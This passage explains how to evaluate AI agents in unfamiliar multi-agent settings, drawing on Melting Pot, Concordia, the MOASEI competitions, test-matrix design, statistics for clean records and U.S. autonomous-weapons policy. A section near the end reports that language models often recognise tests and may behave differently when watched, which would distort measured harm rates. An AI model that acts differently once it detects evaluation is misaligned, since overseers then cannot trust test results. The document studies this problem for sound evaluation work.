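Training in more worlds doesn't guarantee that the agent will meet the change that matters, either. Someone decides what a generator can vary, and everything else stays fixed in every world it makes. If PAIRED's designer can move walls but can't set the number of missiles, the agent will never run short of missiles, however many mazes it sees. Gigaflow's drivers met an enormous range of traffic, but never a police officer waving cars through a red light. A language model can propose changes that the programmers didn't list, but the simulator still needs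 rules for them and a reward that depends on how well the agent responds.

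## How to widen the scenarios in an evaluation

Any set of training worlds leaves something out, so developers need to test agents in situations the training didn't cover. A thousand duels with full ammunition give a precise win rate for those duels, but they don't show how the agent would do in a fight with three sides or half the ammunition. A tester who changes everything at once can't tell which change caused a failure, so a good design varies the other actors, the supplies and the rules separately, at least at first.

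### Melting Pot: familiar worlds, unfamiliar players

Melting Pot is a collection of multiplayer games for testing reinforcement learning agents. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues introduced it in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021). Each test, called a scenario, combines a substrate with a background population. The substrate is the physical world, including the map, the objects and the rules of physics. The background population is all the agents in that world except the ones being tested, which form the focal population.

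Developers may train their agents in a substrate as much as they like, but never in a scenario, which tests the agents with unfamiliar players in that same substrate. The agents can't learn during the test. Suppose eight agents have learned to share an orchard without stripping it bare, and the tester replaces three of them with players who pick every apple they can reach. If the harvest collapses, the newcomers must be the cause, because the orchard and the number of players haven't changed.

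Lanctot and colleagues' joint-policy correlation also pairs agents with partners they didn't train with, but all of those partners learned by the same method. In Melting Pot, designers can choose unfamiliar partners that behave in particular ways.

Melting Pot's games have between two and 16 players, and most have about eight. A 2022 version, Melting Pot 2.0, has 50 substrates and more than 256 scenarios, according to *marl-jax* (2023), a paper on training software. The scenarios include a wide range of unfamiliar players, but each game has a set number of players, and the scenarios don't change its physical environment. Melting Pot is therefore better for testing how agents respond to unfamiliar players than to additional ones, and testing how they respond to a shortage would require a new substrate.

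### The Concordia contest

*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) applies the same design to language models. It reports on a contest at the 2024 NeurIPS machine-learning conference, with 197 participants and agents from 25 teams. Every agent ran on the same small model, Google's Gemma 2, so no team could win by paying for a better one. The teams wrote the software around the model, such as memory and planning steps. Agents described what they wanted to do in ordinary language, and a "game master", also a language model, decided what happened.

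The evaluation used five worlds. In one, merchants haggled over fruit. In the others, friends tried to agree on a pub, workers decided whether to strike, two villages negotiated an alliance against raiders, and contestants on a reality show played short games in which they could gain by betraying each other.

A scenario has three ingredients:

G = (E, ρ, m)

Here E is the substrate, ρ is the strategy of the background players, and m is the mode. In resident mode, most players are copies of the tested agent and a minority follow ρ. In visitor mode, the tested agent is in the minority. Bakhtin and colleagues made a similar contrast when they tested DORA in Diplomacy.

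An agent can do well in one mode and badly in the other. Suppose a worker joins a strike only after seeing three others join. In visitor mode, among four committed strikers, the worker joins and the strike succeeds. In resident mode, four copies of the worker wait for one another and nobody strikes. Resident mode can also test whether a group's cooperation survives a few members who exploit it. Visitor mode can test whether an agent picks up the customs of a group it has just joined.

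Teams had two months to develop their agents on public scenarios. The organisers then tested the agents on 14 held-back scenarios and rescaled the scores so that 0 was the lowest possible result and 1 the highest. The average score was 0.426. In one scenario the agents came close to 0.9, but they did poorly in most. Average scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower in scenarios that called for persuasion, with similar drops for negotiation, coordination, following conventions and discouraging antisocial behaviour. Only five agents did significantly better than a baseline called the rational agent.

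Agents commonly got distracted from the task, made selfish decisions or lost sight of their goals. Smith and colleagues often attribute these failures to the underlying model, Gemma 2. It is far weaker than current models, so the scores are a poor guide to what agents can do now. Several teams also reported much higher scores on the public scenarios than on the hidden ones, which is a more lasting result. These teams had probably fitted their agents to the scenarios they could see, and a contest without hidden scenarios would not have revealed this.

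The rankings also depended on who else was playing. The agent that ranked first in the main evaluation came last of six in the final, where the top agents and the baseline played one another. It finished below even the baseline, and the agent that had ranked fourth won. Elo ratings can be noisy when agents are closely matched, but a fall from first to last is a good reason not to choose an agent based on its results against one set of opponents.

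### The MOASEI competitions

In Melting Pot and Concordia, all the agents in a scenario are normally present from the start. The Methods for Open Agent Systems Evaluation Initiative (MOASEI) runs competitions in which agents, tasks or abilities change during play. *Second MOASEI Competition at AAMAS'2026* (Patino, Billings and colleagues, 2026) describes the two held so far.

The 2025 competition had three tracks. In the firefighting track, firefighters came and went while fires spread. In the cybersecurity track, agents defended a computer network against a changing team of attackers. In the ride-sharing track, drivers picked up passengers who appeared over time. Eleven teams registered and four submitted agents, none for the ride-sharing track. The best firefighting entries did about as well as the best simple rule. The winning cybersecurity agent scored its options by weighted factors.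 It earned strong rewards while patching less and monitoring more than the baselines.

The 2026 competition added a second firefighting track, in which the agents' water capacity and range could also change. Eight teams registered, but only one, DLC, submitted an agent, and it entered the ride-sharing track. DLC's program planned routes for all the drivers and planned again whenever a new passenger appeared. Patino and colleagues compared it with simple rules over 213 runs:

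| Method | Passengers delivered | Average wait | Average ride |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy rule, better version | 15.38 | 25.48 | 12.14 |
| Greedy rule, other version | 14.54 | 30.04 | 12.07 |
| DLC | 13.62 | 24.13 | 34.87 |
| First come, first served, better version | 10.80 | 39.72 | 14.21 |
| Random choices | 7.40 | 31.28 | 48.55 |

DLC had the shortest waits, so it would have ranked first in a report that gave only waiting times. But both greedy rules delivered more passengers, and DLC's passengers took 59.0 units of simulated time to reach their destinations, including the wait, compared with 37.6 under the better greedy rule.

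Five entries in two years are too few to show whether learning or planning copes better with change, and Patino and colleagues draw no broad conclusion from 2026. Nobody entered the harder 2026 tracks, in which agents or their abilities change, and the ride-sharing track changes only the passengers. Patino and colleagues think clearer examples and ready-made starter agents would attract more teams. For now, the simple rules are a useful check, because an elaborate agent that can't beat them probably isn't adapting well.

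### Building a test matrix

A developer with one agent to test doesn't need a competition. The work can start with a list of everything the training simulation kept fixed. SAIL-ON's eight novelty levels are a helpful checklist, provided the developer adds scarcity, which has no level of its own. For an agent that trained on duels, part of the list might be:

| What training fixed | Value in training | Values to test |
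|---|---|---|
| Number of actors | Two | Three, four, five |
| Type of newcomer | None | Attacker, patient rival, potential ally, bystander |
| Ammunition | Full | Full, half, a quarter |
| When newcomers enter | Never | At the start, halfway |

The patient rival waits for the others to weaken each other before attacking. Each combination of values is one cell of a test matrix, which has 3 × 4 × 3 × 2 = 72 cells.

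Next, the developer can change one factor at a time, perhaps starting from the cell closest to training, which has three actors, an attacker, full ammunition and entry at the start. Changing each factor separately adds 2 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 8 cells. If the agent copes with all of them except the two with less ammunition, the developer knows to investigate how it handles limited ammunition.

Some failures appear only when two things change together. In a simple example using Lanchester's battle model, a force of 100 fights one of 80, and in some versions a fresh force of 50 then attacks the winner.

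| Starting force | No newcomer | Newcomer of 50 arrives afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | Wins, with 60 left | Wins both battles, with 33 left |
| 90 | Wins, with 41 left | Wins the first battle, loses the second |

The force survives either a 10% shortage or a newcomer, but not both together, so a tester who changed one factor at a time would have missed the failure.

Testing all 72 cells would catch every combination, but 12 are enough to include every pair of values at least once. There can't be fewer than 12, because four types of newcomer and three numbers of actors already make 12 pairs. This selection works:

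| Newcomer | Three actors | Four actors | Five actors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Full ammunition, halfway | Half, at the start | A quarter, halfway |
| Patient rival | Half, at the start | A quarter, halfway | Full, at the start |
| Potential ally | A quarter, at the start | Full, halfway | Half, halfway |
| Bystander | Full, at the start | Half, halfway | A quarter, at the start |

Any two values from different factors, such as "five actors" and "half ammunition", appear together in at least one cell. When the agent fails in a cell, the tester can find the combination responsible by changing the cell's values back one by one until the failure disappears.

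Twelve cells can still miss a failure that occurs only when three particular values combine. This matrix has 102 such combinations, and the selection includes 48 of them. Covering them all would take at least 36 cells. Developers may want to add some combinations by hand, such as a patient rival present from the start when ammunition is down to a quarter.

### How many runs are enough

Reid and colleagues distinguish capability, the ability to succeed under given conditions, from reliability, the ability to succeed consistently over repeated trials. Reliability matters most in many uses, and a few successful runs are weak evidence of it.

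Suppose an agent fails with probability p in a certain cell. The chance of seeing no failures in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still plausible after a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the p that solves

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For 100 runs, p is 0.0295, so an agent that never failed in those runs could still have a failure rate of about 3%. For n runs, p is roughly 3/n.

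| Runs without a failure | Failure rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

With 12 cells, it is more likely that at least one bad cell will show no failures by chance. If every cell had a true failure rate of 3%, the chance of this happening in 100 runs per cell would be about 44%. With about 180 runs per cell, it would fall below 5%.

The runs also have to be independent. A simulation with no randomness gives the same result every time, so 100 runs of it give no more evidence than one. The bound covers only the conditions in the cell, so 100 clean runs against one scripted attacker give good evidence about that attacker but much less about others.

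### Newcomers from independent testers

If developers train their agent on the matrix they built, it no longer tests how the agent handles unfamiliar situations. People outside the development team should therefore supply a final set of actors that the developers have never seen. SAIL-ON kept its test builders apart from its agent builders for the same reason.

The number of newcomers matters more than the number of runs. Suppose the testers build 20 newcomers and run each 100 times, and the agent copes every time. If the 20 are a random sample of the newcomers the testers might have built, then by the formula for clean records the agent could still fail against up to 13.9% of those possible newcomers. For the same 2,000 runs, it would be better to build 200 newcomers and run each ten times, if the testers can.

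Independent testers should also tell the developers as little as possible about why the agent failed, or replace the new actors in the test afterwards. Once the developers have corrected a failure, the actor that exposed it should be counted as training material. For example, repeating the first ring attack on KataGo would have been a poor test of its defences, because other ring attacks still worked.

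### Hard or just unfamiliar?

An agent may score badly in a scenario because its training didn't prepare it, or because no agent could do well there. The highest possible score might depend, for example, on whether the agent's partners are willing to cooperate. You can't tell which explanation is right from an average score such as Concordia's 0.426.

A specialist baseline helps. The developer trains a second agent for that cell alone, with the same kind of network and a similar amount of computing power, and sees how well it does. Then

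normalised score = (agent − chance) / (specialist − chance)

For example, one cell has four actors, two of them attackers who have joined the original duel, and half the usual ammunition. If all four were equally good, each would win 25% of the fights. If the tested agent wins 30% and a specialist trained for this cell wins 45%, the normalised score is (30 − 25) / (45 − 25) = 0.25, so the agent achieves a quarter of the advantage that such training could have given it. If the specialist also won only 30%, the score would be 1, and the low win rate would show that the cell is hard for any agent of this kind.

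The win rate expected by chance differs between cells. When two bystanders replace the attackers, only two actors are fighting, and equally matched fighters would each win half the time.

The score also needs more runs than a plain win rate, because it is a ratio of two uncertain differences. With 100 fights for each agent, a score of 0.25 has a 95% range of about −0.2 to 0.7, which is almost useless. With 1,000 fights each, the range narrows to between 0.1 and 0.4.

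Comparing the tested agent with a specialist can also mislead. A badly trained specialist makes the tested agent look better than it is, just as a weak antagonist in PAIRED can hide an agent's shortfall. A specialist trained against the same newcomers that appear in the test may have learned their quirks, which the tested agent had no chance to do. The specialist should train with newcomers of the same type and then face different ones in the test.

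Leaving out this comparison can make an agent look much less adaptable than it is. So, Jang and Kim (2026), in *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown*, studied teams of language-model agents in which a program chooses each agent's role and who sends messages to whom, using a small set of practice questions. They report that one such team scored 63.5% on the legal questions it was set up for and 55.8% on average in five other subjects. They present this as a marked decline. But their own results include specialists for each subject:

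| Test subject | Team set up for law | Team set up for that subject |
|---|---|---|
| Detective puzzles | 44.2% | 47.9% |
| Questions that span several documents | 57.4% | 58.4% |
| Science | 41.8% | 38.9% |
| Mathematics | 65.5% | 63.8% |
| Common sense | 70.0% | 72.5% |
| Average | 55.8% | 56.3% |

The legal team was only half a point behind the specialists, so almost all of the decline comes from harder questions. Another team, set up for true-or-false questions, did fail elsewhere, scoring 0.6% on the legal questions, where the legal team scored 63.5%. One agent answered "True" to a multiple-choice question.

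### What to record besides winning

The main point from So and colleagues is that a team can give the right answers while its teamwork breaks down. The legal team did slightly better on science than the science team, but its agents had largely stopped doing their assigned jobs. In one case, an agent whose role was to extract legal text tried to do the physics calculation itself.

To measure this, So and colleagues gave each agent a role-alignment score:

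R = S₁ × (1 − S₂)

S₁ is how similar the agent's output is to its role description, and S₂ is how similar it is to the other agents' output. An agent with S₁ = 0.6 and S₂ = 0.5 scores 0.3. If all the agents start solving the whole problem and S₂ rises to 0.9, the score drops to 0.06. The legal team's role alignment on science questions was only 22% of its level on legal questions. A second metric measured whether messages between agents influenced their output and were useful. It was negative for the legal team in most other subjects, which means the messages had an influence but were mostly unhelpful.

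The role measure is crude because an answer about physics will resemble a legal job description less than an answer about law will, even if the agent does its job well. Part of the drop is therefore automatic. But a separate check supports the same conclusion. When a language model sorted 100 records of the teams' work by type of failure, about 59% of the failures involved roles or communication, such as repeating a step or ignoring another agent's message. If a right answer came from one strong model working alone, there is little reason to expect good teamwork on a problem that no single agent can solve.

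For an agent trained on duels, the equivalent is to record what happened during the fight as well as who won. Three measurements are especially useful when a test adds actors or removes supplies.

An evaluation should count harm to bystanders separately from wins. If it combines them in one score, an agent can make up for hitting civilians by winning more often. The count should include indirect harm where possible, such as leaving a bystander in the path of another fighter.

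The resources an agent has left after a win show whether it could fight again. Two agents may both win 60 of 100 fights, one with 40% of its ammunition left on average and the other with 5%. Their win rates are equal, but only the first is likely to have enough left to fight a rival that waits for the duel to end before attacking.

Whether the agent noticed the newcomer is harder to measure. One way is to run the same situation twice, with and without the newcomer, and compare the probabilities the agent gives to its next move:

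difference = ½ Σ | π(a | with newcomer) − π(a | without newcomer) |

Suppose the agent advances with probability 0.7, shoots with 0.2 and holds with 0.1. Once the newcomer is in view, the probabilities are 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. The difference is ½ × (0.3 + 0 + 0.3) = 0.3. If the agent's inputs leave out the newcomer, the difference is exactly zero until the newcomer affects something the agent can observe. Testers who can't see a model's probabilities can run each version many times and compare how often it picks each move.

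A large difference may reflect a foolish response, and a small one may be fine, since some newcomers are best ignored and SAIL-ON's agents sometimes coped with changes they hadn't detected. The measurement is most useful for explaining a failure, because an agent that didn't notice the newcomer needs better inputs, while one that noticed and chose badly needs better training.

### Actors that nobody thought of

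The most basic weakness of a test matrix is that the dangerous newcomer is the one missing from the list, and adding cells can't remove that weakness. But testers can make the list more manageable if they describe newcomers by what they can do, want and know instead of by identity. For example, an ambulance and a television van pose much the same problem for an armed drone, since both are unarmed and move unpredictably, and their crews have a reason to approach the fighting.

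Testers can also check what the agent does when it can't identify an actor. Some cells of the matrix could include an actor that fits none of the known types and let the agent pause, keep its distance or ask a person. An agent that uses these options sensibly is safer with unlisted actors than one that treats every newcomer as an enemy. The matrix can't show that the agent will always use them sensibly, so honest testers would report the range of actors they tested and claim nothing beyond it.

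Cost is an easier problem to solve. At 100 runs per cell, the full matrix requires 7,200 runs and the 12-cell selection requires 1,200. If each run costs $5, as it might for a language-model agent in a long task, the full matrix costs $36,000 and the selection costs $6,000. Adding a fifth factor with three values, such as visibility, would triple the full matrix to 216 cells, but 12 well-chosen cells would still cover every pair of values from different factors.

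Testers can save more runs by starting with 20 per cell. A cell where the agent fails 20% of the time has a 99% chance of showing at least one failure in 20 runs, so 240 runs will expose most of the serious weaknesses. The larger numbers are necessary only where the agent looks safe and a rare failure would be severe. In fast simulators such as the one for Generals.io, the runs take almost no time, and most of the work is designing believable newcomers.

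Simulated newcomers may behave unlike real ones. Concordia's organisers gave background players recognisable human habits, such as cooperating only when others do or refusing to compromise, but real people have more than a few fixed habits. An agent's success with simulated people is therefore weaker evidence of how it will treat real people than a failure is. If it shoots a simulated bystander for walking towards it, it has a real weakness as long as real bystanders might also walk towards it. But if it copes with a bystander who walks in a straight line, it may still fail with one who runs, hides or waves.

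Testers can reduce the problem by drawing newcomers from several sources, including scripts, agents trained by different methods, and people. If the agent does well with scripted newcomers and badly with people, the scripts were too easy. Hiring people is expensive, so it makes sense to use them in the test conditions where the agent's results vary most from one simulated newcomer to another.

### When a model recognises the test

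Language models can sometimes detect that a scenario is a test. A post by cheema (2026), *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, quotes the results Anthropic published in November for Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal state reviewed transcripts from an automated audit, and a judge scored each one from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a substantive choice.

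| Model | Transcripts that scored 6 or more |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable and Mythos as the same underlying model, with extra safeguards on Fable. The finding therefore fits the behaviour of Fable 5.2, which recognised the vending-machine simulation as a test.

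Anthropic's published results give little or no estimate of how much the model's behaviour changes when it recognises a test, or in which direction, as cheema points out. The effect could be large. Suppose a model harms a bystander in 1% of the test runs it recognises as tests and in 5% of the others. If it recognises 43% of all the runs, the tester measures 0.43 × 1% + 0.57 × 5%, or about 3.3%, when the rate in real use would be 5%. The error could also go the other way, because a model that believes it is in a game may be more willing to attack than one that thinks the people are real.

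Wider scenarios can make it easier for a model to recognize that it is being tested. If an ally, a shortage and a stranger all arrive at exactly the halfway point, the scenario looks designed. Testers can vary the timing, include long stretches in which nothing unusual happens, and base newcomers on records of real events. They can also compare two versions of the same scenario, one with obvious signs of a test and one without. If the model behaves the same way in both, it matters less whether it recognizes the test. Under Anthropic's published principles for Claude, the model should behave consistently whether or not it thinks it is being tested, and it may mention that it suspects a test.

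The problem affects only models that have learned what tests are. The Generals.io agent never learned this, so its behaviour can't depend on whether it believes a game is real.

### What the Pentagon requires

Some testing is compulsory for weapons. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) covers the design, development, testing and use of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. It calls for realistic tests that show a system works as expected against adversaries who adapt, and it requires the system to be robust enough to minimize unintended attacks. AGORA's AI policy database entry, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, notes that people must be able to step in if a weapon starts to operate in unintended ways. Senior officials must also review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. The Department of Defense describes this review as an addition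 to the extensive testing it requires for every weapon.

The original 2012 version already listed "unanticipated situations on the battlefield" among the causes of failure, according to the Federation of American Scientists. It also defined an unintended engagement as one that damages people or objects the operators didn't mean to target, which would include a neutral aircraft or a civilian town.

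The directive sets goals for testing but, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, has no specific testing protocols for AI. A team could therefore test an agent thoroughly against one adaptive enemy, in otherwise realistic conditions, and never include a third party.

The January 2023 version of the directive was still the latest in March 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). In June, a presidential memorandum ordered an update, which NOTUS says was due by early September. The update was still pending in late July, when Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argued for tighter definitions. The memorandum also orders standard methods for testing and evaluating high-security AI systems, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). Those methods could specify details that the directive does not,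 such as how many outside actors a test must include, who supplies them and how many runs each setting needs.
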